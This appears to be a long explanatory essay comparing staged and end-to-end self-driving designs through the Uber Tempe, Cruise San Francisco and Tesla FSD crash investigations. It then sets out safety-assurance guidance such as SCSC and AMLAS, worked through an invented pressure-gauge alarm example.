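Accident investigators have to work with whatever a system recorded before it failed. Two detailed investigations, of Uber and Cruise vehicles, examined driving systems made of stages. A third, still open, concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the best-known product associated with end-to-end learning.

### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

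On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

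The driving system worked in three steps:

1. Perception software combined data from lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras. It tracked each object and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. Prediction software forecast the object's path from two things: a goal typical of its label, such as following a lane, and its tracking history, the positions where the system had already detected it.
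3. Planning software changed the car's speed or steering if a predicted path crossed its own.

The recorded outputs show what the first two steps produced as the car approached the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and following the left lane |
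| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the prediction software stopped using the object's tracking history. If the woman was walking at a normal pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have moved 1.4 metres across the road between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact. Her positions at those two times are enough to calculate her speed and predict that she would walk another 5.9 metres in the remaining 4.2 seconds, into the path of the car. But at 4.2 seconds the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", so the software had only one usable position and predicted that the object would stay still.

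Keeping the history might not have been enough. When the label briefly stayed the same, the software assigned the woman the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in that lane and predicted that she would travel along it. Even if the software had correctly labelled her a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because the designers had not included jaywalking among the goals. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only from her observed movement, and only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

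The system had detected her about 350 feet away, early enough to stop. A better classifier might have prevented the crash, but so might a prediction stage that could tolerate a changing label, so no single stage is to blame. The interface between the two stages lacked a contract stating how often a label could change before the predictions became unusable. A team could have looked for this weakness by replaying recordings of pedestrians, switching their labels at random, and checking whether the predicted paths still crossed the road.

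### The one-second delay

The planning software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another design decision prevented a strong response. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed it to withhold emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The car did not warn the operator when this second began.

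After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe, it sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay would not have prevented this crash. The settings capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the maximum would have taken 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the time remaining. Earlier braking would have reduced the impact speed, but the system had already lost most of its opportunity to slow down in the preceding four seconds.

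These rules also depended on an attentive operator, but the operator was looking down at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations and independent track tests suggest that this system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

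Uber later made the prediction software keep an object's history when its label changed, added jaywalking as a possible goal, removed the braking delay and left Volvo's system on. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The new software included many changes, so the simulation can't show which of them was sufficient.

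The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Without the recorded labels and predicted paths, investigators would have had a sensor recording but little direct evidence of why the car barely slowed down.

### San Francisco, 2023: a wrong position and a wrong map

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause, and later filed its review with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

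Exponent reviewed the car's recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the car had correctly detected, labelled and tracked both, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. The planning software received these predictions but checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own. It had no rule for the possibility that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide with each other and that the collision might send someone into the car's lane.

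This omission may not have changed the outcome of the first impact. Exponent calculated that, to avoid hitting the pedestrian, the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, about when she landed in its lane. It requested braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well.

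The dragging had a different cause, which involved several stages:

1. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used for tracking could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the tracked position was wrong.
2. The collision detector used that position to work out where the impact had occurred, and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
3. For this side impact, the car's rules called for a stop in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.
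4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge. The software therefore rejected the place where it had stopped and moved the car forward.

The car reached 7.7 mph before an abnormal difference in wheel rotation triggered an immediate stop. Exponent identified the false side impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. On this account, the car should have stayed still if either value had been correct, because a correct impact location would have led to an emergency stop and a correct map would have made the car's existing position acceptable.

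Exponent also used the recordings to rule out one possible cause. The pedestrian's label had been intermittent, as in Tempe, but this did not affect what the car did after the collision, because the rules in that part of the system treated all objects other than vehicles the same way, whether they were labeled "pedestrian" or "unknown". Errors in the tracked position could still affect the car's response.

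One of the car's cameras recorded the pedestrian's feet and lower legs until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never tracked them, and it did not take them into account when it decided to pull over. A human driver would have noticed the impact and, in Exponent's view, would not have driven on without investigating.

Outsiders can check less of this account than of the Tempe report. Exponent was working for Cruise and relied on the company's data. Much of the technical detail is blacked out in the public version of its review. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent's finding that the first impact may have been unavoidable favoured Cruise, but its findings about the dragging did not.

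For good recordings to help regulators, the company also has to explain them. A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators and city officials on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play the full video at the meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not point out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

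### Tesla and the missing intermediate record

The closest thing to an official investigation of an end-to-end driving system concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives under its owner's supervision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating FSD crashes in glare, airborne dust and similar conditions since October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first phase, which covered nine crashes, one fatal.

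FSD uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

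Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are different faults. The first suggests a problem with tracking over time, while the second suggests that the vehicle never became distinct enough in the images. NHTSA's public summary doesn't separate them. It is also unclear from the summary whether investigators had a record of the detected vehicles or inferred the failures from how the cars behaved. Even with such a record, they would need to know whether FSD used it to choose its path or only produced it as a side output.

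NHTSA does not describe how FSD is divided internally or call it end-to-end. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and the summary does not give the software version for each crash, so it can't show that an end-to-end model was driving in all nine crashes.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting.

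NHTSA then moved the case to a more detailed phase, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The opening summary for that phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), adds six recent incidents for analysis. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

A separate investigation concerns possible traffic violations. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA set out to assess whether FSD accurately detects signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it responds appropriately. Separating these questions is useful even if the software doesn't separate the tasks, as it was when *DecompoVision* divided the test of an object detector. A car that runs a red light after displaying it correctly needs a different investigation from one that displayed the light as green.

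Tesla has found it slow to assemble the evidence. CBT News reported that the company told regulators it had to review thousands of records by hand. According to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026), the crash data Tesla still owed in February included video, event recorder logs, and messages from the car's internal network. Video and vehicle records can show what was in front of a car and what the car did, but not necessarily what the driving software had detected.

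System design is not the only reason the Uber and Tesla investigations differ. The NTSB spent 20 months on one death, with a detailed dataset from Uber, and published its full report. NHTSA has published short summaries of an open investigation into many crashes. Investigators can also experiment on an end-to-end model. With Tesla's cooperation, they could run the model on the recorded images, digitally remove the glare, and check whether it now brakes. This could show that glare caused the failure, but not which internal step the glare disrupted.

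### Why crash counts can't rank the designs

None of these investigations compares a staged system with an end-to-end model on the same roads, with the same sensors and supervision. Uber's car had lidar, radar and 11 cameras, followed mapped routes and carried a paid operator. Cruise's car also had lidar but had nobody on board to take over. Tesla's cars have only cameras, and customers supervise them on roads they choose themselves.

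Human supervision alone could reverse a ranking of driving systems by crash rate. Suppose one fleet makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and its drivers correct 95 of them, while a driverless fleet makes 5. If every uncorrected error leads to a crash, both fleets record 5 crashes per million miles, although the first system makes 20 times as many dangerous errors.

Accident reports also omit the crashes that a design prevented. If an engineer notices a flickering label during testing and fixes it, there is no crash to report. The readable outputs of staged systems may prevent some accidents, and end-to-end models may avoid others that a narrow interface would have caused, but neither benefit would appear in the reports. Uber's vehicles had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, so even a serious fault can stay hidden through a lot of driving.

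Missing reports make the selection worse. In a letter about Tesla's data, Senator Markey argues that some of the most serious incidents may be missing because no data reached the company, which leaves "a self-selected dataset". Markey is a critic of Tesla, but NHTSA is also concerned about under-reporting.

The investigations are better evidence of how failures happen. The Tempe report shows that an interface can discard information that the next stage needs. The San Francisco review shows that an error in one value can pass through several sets of rules that otherwise work as designed. Neither investigation shows how often such failures occur.

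### Why companies choose different designs

According to Ullrich and colleagues, most automated driving systems are still modular and use learning inside modules such as perception and planning. Among the best-known companies, Mobileye and Waymo favour structured or mixed designs, while Tesla and the British company Wayve favour end-to-end learning. Each choice has a good engineering argument for it and also suits the company's business.

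Mobileye's argument is the one Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua made about redundant detectors that rarely fail together. Mobileye sells detection systems to carmakers, so it also benefits if carmakers accept that they need several. The Tempe crash supports redundancy, since Volvo's separate braking system might have helped, but separate systems can also work alongside an end-to-end model.

Waymo's taxis have no human driver to catch errors. Conventional code can check a planned path against a list of detected objects before the car follows it, and investigators can examine the list afterwards. Waymo's business depends on regulators and passengers accepting driverless cars, so it benefits from a design it can present as checkable. The San Francisco accident shows that these checks depend on the accuracy of the values they receive.

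End-to-end learning is most attractive where a designer can't list everything that matters. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes with similar free space ahead of the car. In one, a motorway lane is clear beside a traffic jam. In the other, a school bus is waiting just after school ends, so children may step out between parked cars. A planner that receives only a map of free space can't distinguish the two scenes. A designer can add school buses to the interface, but still has to anticipate other missing details, much as Uber's designers omitted jaywalking. An end-to-end model can use such details without anyone specifying them, if its training data contain enough examples.

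Tesla can readily collect those examples because it has millions of cars on the road. A driver's steering and braking serve as training labels, so nobody has to mark each object by hand. Tesla also has a strong commercial reason to prefer a system that learns from camera images, since it has already sold the cars and adding sensors would be expensive. Its argument about learning from large amounts of data doesn't show that cameras are sufficient in glare, which NHTSA is investigating.

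Wayve supplies driving software to carmakers whose vehicles have different cameras and other sensors. With a general model, a team could retrain for each vehicle instead of rebuilding a chain of hand-designed stages. A general model also makes the software easier to sell to many customers. Whether this approach saves work depends on how much retraining each vehicle needs and how much of the safety evidence carries over to the next one.

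Kapse offers a more general way to choose a design, using 12 yes-or-no questions about safety rules, the driving environment, data and deployment. The method's recommendation fully or partly matched the developers' design for seven of ten published systems. This shows some agreement with past practice, but it doesn't show that the developers chose the safer design.

Staged and end-to-end designs have also become more alike. Cruise's staged system contained an end-to-end learned model that predicted future paths from tracked objects and scene information. Tesla has separate software for detecting poor visibility. Jointly trained research models such as UniAD fall in between. The evidence an investigator could recover after a crash depends on which intermediate values the car records, whether the planner can act on anything else, and whether the company will hand over the recordings. An investigator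 can infer little of this from the label "modular" or "end-to-end."

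## Safety guidance: how stages enter an assurance argument

An assessor usually has to approve or reject a system before it has had any accidents to investigate, so she relies on the argument its developers make. Safety guidance describes what experienced engineers expect that argument to contain.

### Why safety engineers suggested combining algorithms

In traditional safety software, engineers break a requirement such as "stop before the barrier" into smaller ones until each corresponds to a few lines of code. An assessor can then trace any line back to the requirement it serves. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2019) point out in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the first version of the SCSC's guidance, that learned algorithms have no such link between requirements and code. An assessor can follow the calculation, but it is hard to tell why it produces the desired behaviour.

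The earlier version of the SCSC guidance prefers low-complexity methods because of the need for explanation, but acknowledges that these may perform too poorly alone. It therefore suggests combining several, "either in series or in parallel". The 2022 version keeps this passage and adds that explainability and performance are generally in tension. Neither version cites a study to support the suggestion.

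The experiments on staged systems only partly support it. Dividing the task reduced accuracy on the bird photographs but not measurably on the retinal scans or knee X-rays, and in all three cases the stage that received the image was still a deep network. These systems joined complex parts through a readable interface rather than combining simple algorithms.

Dividing the gauge alarm restores some of the missing chain of requirements. "Sound the alarm above 8 bar" leads to "measure the angle to within 2.7 degrees", which leads to "place each mark within three pixels". The chain stops there because no line of code in the dial-finding network corresponds to placing a mark. As SCSC explains, the training data then encode the requirement implicitly, and nobody can review it directly. But a reviewer can check whether the four points marked on each photograph are in the right place, which is easier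 than judging whether thousands of photographs labeled "alarm" or "no alarm" adequately represent a pressure limit.

### Stages in series and channels in parallel

Channels in parallel do the same job, so they provide the redundancy that stages in series lack. SCSC recommends designing for wrong outputs, because even the best learned component will probably make errors orders of magnitude more often than conventional safety-critical software. It describes three arrangements:

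- Conventional code checks each output and reruns the model if the output is invalid. It is hard to write a check that gives enough protection without restricting the model too much.
- Several models do the same job and vote. If they share much of their training data, they may all make the same mistake.
- A learned model runs beside simple conventional software that is always safe but performs poorly, and a switch chooses between them. Most of the burden of assurance can then rest on the conventional software and the switch.

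Carmakers use "decomposition" for something close to the parallel arrangement. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, engineers grade safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. They may meet one grade D requirement with two elements that each follow the rules for grade B, as long as the elements are sufficiently independent and each can meet the requirement alone.

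This rule does not justify lower grades for stages in series. The gauge team might justify a lower grade for the camera system if a separate pressure switch on the pipe could also sound the alarm. But they could not justify one for the dial-finding stage by pointing to the angle stage that follows, because the angle stage cannot work unless the dial has been found. The similar names make this an easy mistake, and an assessor could take "we decomposed the task" as a claim of redundancy.

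### Preprocessing errors and incident records

One objective in SCSC is that preprocessing must not introduce errors. A faulty script can corrupt every training example, so the working group compares preprocessing software to tools for building safety-critical software. These tools can insert errors into the finished product, so aviation rules require stronger evidence for them than for tools that can only fail to detect errors.

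The working group treats preprocessing while the system is running separately from preprocessing of the training data. The team's argument therefore needs to cover the code that straightens the gauge image twice, once for the training images and once for the images from the pipe. If a developer writes the training version in one programming language and an engineer rewrites it in another for the camera, the two versions may shrink images by slightly different methods. The angle stage would then receive images slightly different from those in its training data, even though each version passes its own tests.

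Another objective is for developers to store enough information to reconstruct what the algorithm did before an incident. How far back the records must go can affect the design. If the gauge camera takes one image a second, it takes about 2.6 million in 30 days. Uncompressed, at one byte per value, those images take up about 390 GB. The ten numbers that the stages produce for each image (eight coordinates, an angle and a pressure) take up only about 0.1 GB. The team could keep the numbers for 30 days and the images for one day, which takes 13 GB.

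The recorded numbers alone might not be enough to explain a missed alarm. An investigator who finds a recorded angle of 160 degrees needs the photograph to tell whether the needle was really there, and the photograph is gone if nobody notices the missed alarm for two days. SCSC warns that a system may not register its own accident, for instance when a vehicle damages something else and is unharmed. It suggests treating faults found during development as pretend incidents and checking whether the records would have been enough to explain them. The gauge team could do this with little effort by asking an engineer who did not see a fault to diagnose it from the log.

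### From a stop sign to a data set

The SCSC's objectives list what an argument should cover. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives a procedure for building one. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six steps, each of which produces part of a safety case for one learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through an example in which a car must stop at stop signs:

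1. Allocate requirements to the component. The team asks how many signs a careful human driver would miss per 1,000 miles, how many signs the car will pass, how many camera frames it gets of each, and how far it needs to brake. From this they derive three requirements for the object detector. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a false one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
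2. Translate these into requirements on the model. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes, must be at least 0.90. It must stay there across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage to the sign and obstruction.
3. Set requirements on the data. Images must resemble those from the car's camera and show only signs found on UK roads. Each box must contain the whole sign, every type of sign must appear equally often, and the images must cover every viable combination of conditions.
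4. Train candidate models, log the reason for each decision, and choose the best trade-off between missed and false signs among the models that pass.
5. Verify the chosen model on data that its developers have not used, with extra images of difficult cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. The team also adds artificial fog until the model fails, and compares that level with the fog it expects on the road.
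6. Deploy the model and repeat the verification on the car's own computer, which may store the model's weights less precisely.

The translation in step 2 is the hardest to defend. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 80 metres in four seconds, and a camera running at ten frames a second records 40 frames in that time. A detector that misses a sign in two of those frames succeeds in 95% of them, and the misses are harmless. A detector that sees 19 signs perfectly and misses the twentieth in every frame also succeeds in 95% of frames overall, but it could cause a crash. An average score doesn't distinguish between these cases unless the team groups the frames by sign. Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify their choice of score, and they list how to define precise metrics as one of the method's open questions.

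The limit on false signs also depends on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a 1% limit allows 360 frames with false signs an hour. The car is undriveable if the next stage brakes for a sign in any single frame, but isolated errors may not matter if that stage waits for the sign to appear in several frames. The limit is therefore meaningful only together with a statement of what the next stage does.

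AMLAS starts with a component whose place in the system has already been decided, and it contains no instruction to divide a task. A gauge alarm with two learned stages therefore needs two component safety cases, while an end-to-end alarm needs one. Hawkins and colleagues allow less demanding requirements on a learned component when conventional components provide redundancy, but a chain of stages does not provide redundancy.

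Dividing the task may save enough work in step 3 to justify the effort of dividing it, because the data in that step must cover every combination of conditions. Suppose the gauge team distinguishes 48 combinations of lighting, glare and dirt, 25 camera positions and 30 needle positions. An end-to-end model needs images of 48 × 25 × 30 = 36,000 combinations. The dial-finding stage needs only 48 × 25 = 1,200, because the needle's position shouldn't affect it. The angle stage needs 48 × 30 = 1,440, because its images are already straight. The two stages together need 2,640 combinations, about a fourteenth as many as the end-to-end model.

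The saving assumes that the needle's position doesn't matter to the dial-finding stage and that the angle stage receives straight images. The first assumption fails if the needle can cover one of the four marks. The second holds only as far as the marks allow the images to be straightened, so the angle stage also needs examples with marks up to three pixels out. A team that uses the smaller number has to defend both assumptions, which concern the interfaces rather than either model.

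### Aviation and road vehicles

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked out similar ideas in a joint project from 2020 to 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. Engineers often draw the development of conventional systems as a V, with requirements down the left side and the matching tests up the right. The project used a W, which adds a second dip for preparing data, training a model and verifying it before anyone installs it on the aircraft.

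The second dip creates a handover inside a single learned component. The team that trains a network may show that it performs well on their own computers, but the aircraft runs a converted version on different hardware. Cima and colleagues treat it as fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after this conversion. Even a team with an end-to-end model therefore has at least one interface to cover in its assurance argument, between the model it verified and the converted version on the aircraft.

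Their main example is a network that detects other aircraft in camera images, with further software that filters and tracks the detections. They consider how to assign assurance levels to the network and the components around it. They also say that any guarantee on unseen images requires checking that the incoming images match the conditions identified during development.

The project report is more tentative about explanation. It distinguishes methods that work at the level of the system from methods that explain an output, and raises the question of which gaps in the assurance of learning, "if any", either could fill. Identifying the gaps first is reasonable, since an explanation that fills none of them adds nothing to the assurance argument. EASA used the project to inform draft guidance on systems that assist a human, which it opened for consultation in 2021. The project report is for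 information only and makes no commitment about certification.

ISO/PAS 8800 specifically covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It addresses safety requirements, data quality, architectural protection against failures, and the evidence for an assurance argument, so its outline is close to that of AMLAS. They are similar partly because they are related. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than if two groups had reached the same view independently.

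### A safety case for the gauge alarm

A safety case for the invented gauge alarm needs a claim for each of the four stages, one for each of the three interfaces, and one for the assembled system. Suppose the camera takes one image a second, and both learned stages can report that they cannot read an image.

| Part | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dial stage | On at least 99.9% of images, all four marks are within three pixels or the output is "no dial" | Photographs from the pipe with marks placed by hand |
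| Dial stage to straightening code | Both use the same order of marks and the same corner as origin | One shared definition, tests with known points |
| Straightening code | The face comes out head-on if the marks are exact | Review of the geometry, ordinary software tests |
| Straightening code to angle stage | Images in use are like those in the angle stage's tests, including the effect of marks up to three pixels out | Comparison of test images with images from the pipe |
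| Angle stage | On at least 99.9% of such images, the angle is within 2.5 degrees of the truth or the output is "unreadable" | Drawn dials, checked against real photographs |
| Angle stage to alarm code | Both measure degrees clockwise from zero, and "unreadable" never arrives as a number | One shared definition, tests with known angles |
| Alarm code | The alarm sounds at 7.9 bar or more, and a fault warning sounds if an image gives no reading | A run through all 2,701 angles and both fault outputs |
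| Whole system | When the pipe is above 8 bar, the alarm or the fault warning sounds within ten seconds | Tests on the pipe with a second, trusted gauge |

The first seven claims support the eighth by arithmetic. Above 8 bar, the needle is past 216 degrees. A measured angle at most 2.5 degrees too low is still above 213.5 degrees, or 7.9 bar, so the alarm sounds. The learned stages together give a wrong reading on at most 0.2% of images. The camera takes ten images within ten seconds, and one correct reading is enough to sound the alarm.

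If errors on successive images were independent, the chance of ten wrong readings in a row would be 0.002^10, or about 1 in 10^27. This figure is not credible. A critic would first ask what causes the wrong readings, and would challenge the claim that images in use are like those in the tests.

Suppose the team collected its photographs in summer, but condensation forms on the glass on cold nights. The angle stage has never received such an image and reads a streak of water as the needle. Condensation lasts for hours, so all ten readings are wrong together. The rates in the table don't rule this out, because 0.2% of a year is about 17 hours. The alarm could be useless for one whole winter night and still meet both 99.9% targets.

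*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides generic templates for such objections, which it calls "argument defeaters", so that developers can look for them before an assessor does. The gauge team could answer this one by photographing the gauge through a winter, or by wetting the glass and checking that the output becomes "unreadable". They would then have to consider other things that could obscure the gauge, such as frost, spiders and fingerprints. A pressure switch that doesn't use the camera would address all of these objections and would probably be cheaper.

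An end-to-end alarm would have the same weakness. Its safety case would be shorter, with one large claim about the model replacing most of the table, and the critic could object to that claim by citing condensation. In the staged case, she can see that the arithmetic is sound and the problem is in one row. But the team has to maintain three interface claims, two of which concern mistakes that an end-to-end model can't make, such as swapping two coordinates.

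The table also omits faults in the camera and the gauge. If the camera freezes while the pressure is 6 bar, every stage will keep reading the same old image correctly, so all seven supporting claims will hold but the alarm will never sound. A time stamp carried with each image would expose this fault, but testing the stages would not reveal the need for one. The gauge's needle could also stick, in which case even a perfect reading of it would give the wrong pressure.

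Under AMLAS, a component's safety case handles such gaps with a stated assumption that a wider safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. Hawkins and colleagues expect the safety case for the overall system to justify this assumption, and the University of York has a companion method, SACE, for that wider argument. A component's safety case is therefore incomplete by design, and a buyer who receives one from a supplier should ask who has written the safety case for the overall system.

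### When two claims hold each other up

A modular argument can also become circular. In the earlier example of the car merging into a gap, prediction and planning each relied on the other. The gauge alarm avoids this because its stages run in one direction and each claim depends only on earlier ones. That would no longer be true if a later stage fed back into an earlier one.

Suppose the angle stage also reports how confident it is, and the camera uses this score to adjust its exposure. The team writes two contracts:

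- If the image is well exposed, the confidence score is accurate.
- If the confidence score is accurate, the camera keeps the image well exposed.

Both contracts can hold while the system fails. For example, sunlight can overexpose the image and lead the angle stage to report high confidence in a wrong reading, so the camera doesn't adjust. Because the image is badly exposed and the score is inaccurate, neither contract's condition is met, and neither stage has broken its contract. A reviewer who checks each contract separately would find nothing wrong.

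One way to avoid the circularity is to order the claims in time, as the lane-keeping proof described earlier does. If the first image is well exposed, its score is accurate, so the camera exposes the next image well, and so on. For the gauge, however, the step from one image to the next also requires a limit on how fast the light can change. The sun coming out from behind a cloud might exceed that limit, and the two contracts don't guarantee a recovery if it does.

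Another reply is to check one of the assumptions independently. A light meter beside the camera could detect bad exposure without using the confidence score. More generally, Paterson and colleagues recommend that developers log the assumptions behind a deployment, test them once the component is in place, and monitor them during use. They also cite work by Burton and colleagues on contracts for learned components, which aims to let teams verify modules separately under stated assumptions. Monitoring can reveal when an assumption has failed, provided the monitor doesn't fail for the same reason, but it doesn't prove that the assumption will hold.

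An assurance argument can also become circular when a requirement is based on what the model already achieves. Suppose a safety team needs a detection rate for stop signs and asks the developers what their model achieves. The developers say 95%, so 95% becomes the requirement. The component's safety case then shows that the model meets this requirement, and the system's safety case relies on that result, but nobody has shown that 95% is safe. AMLAS guards against this by having the team derive the figure from hazards, braking distances and the performance of human drivers before anyone chooses a model. An assessor can look for the problem by comparing the dates of the requirement and the first test results.

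### How much practice stands behind the guidance

Alexander and colleagues stated in 2019 that their objectives came from theory and that nobody had yet used them in practice. By 2022, several projects had applied them, and the working group clarified one objective and dropped another as a result. The Safety Critical Systems Club still said that the objectives had a much stronger basis in theory than in practice and were not yet "proven through use". Its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) has the same stated aim and scope as the 2022 version.

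The working group also checked its objectives against other guidance, including AMLAS. This comparison can reveal an omission, but not a mistake that the whole profession shares.

AMLAS has had more published use. Paterson and colleagues describe applying it to a system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and a wildfire alert system. They regard these applications as some evidence that the method is applicable, and say they are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case. AMLAS is mainly for models trained on labelled examples, and they do not cover large language models, so a team building a chain of calls to a language model can't follow it as it stands.

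A decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer went into clinical use with an AMLAS safety case, but deployment exposed a hazard that the original hazard analysis had missed. The system could correctly classify a case as cancer while its tissue map marked too little of the diseased tissue. The case would pass a test of the final answer, but a doctor who trusted the map could underestimate the disease. When a staged system shows people an intermediate output, they may rely on it, so that output needs its own safety requirement. The team went back to its hazard analysis, as AMLAS requires.

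These applications show that engineers can follow the guidance on real systems, but not that following it makes a system safer, because nobody built the same system without it for comparison. A small experiment could begin to test this. Researchers could plant ten faults in a gauge alarm, such as a swapped coordinate, a frozen camera and a test set with no wet glass, and give it to several teams to assess. Half the teams would use the guidance and half would work as they normally do. Counting the faults each team found would show whether the guidance helps people notice faults, though it would not measure accidents.
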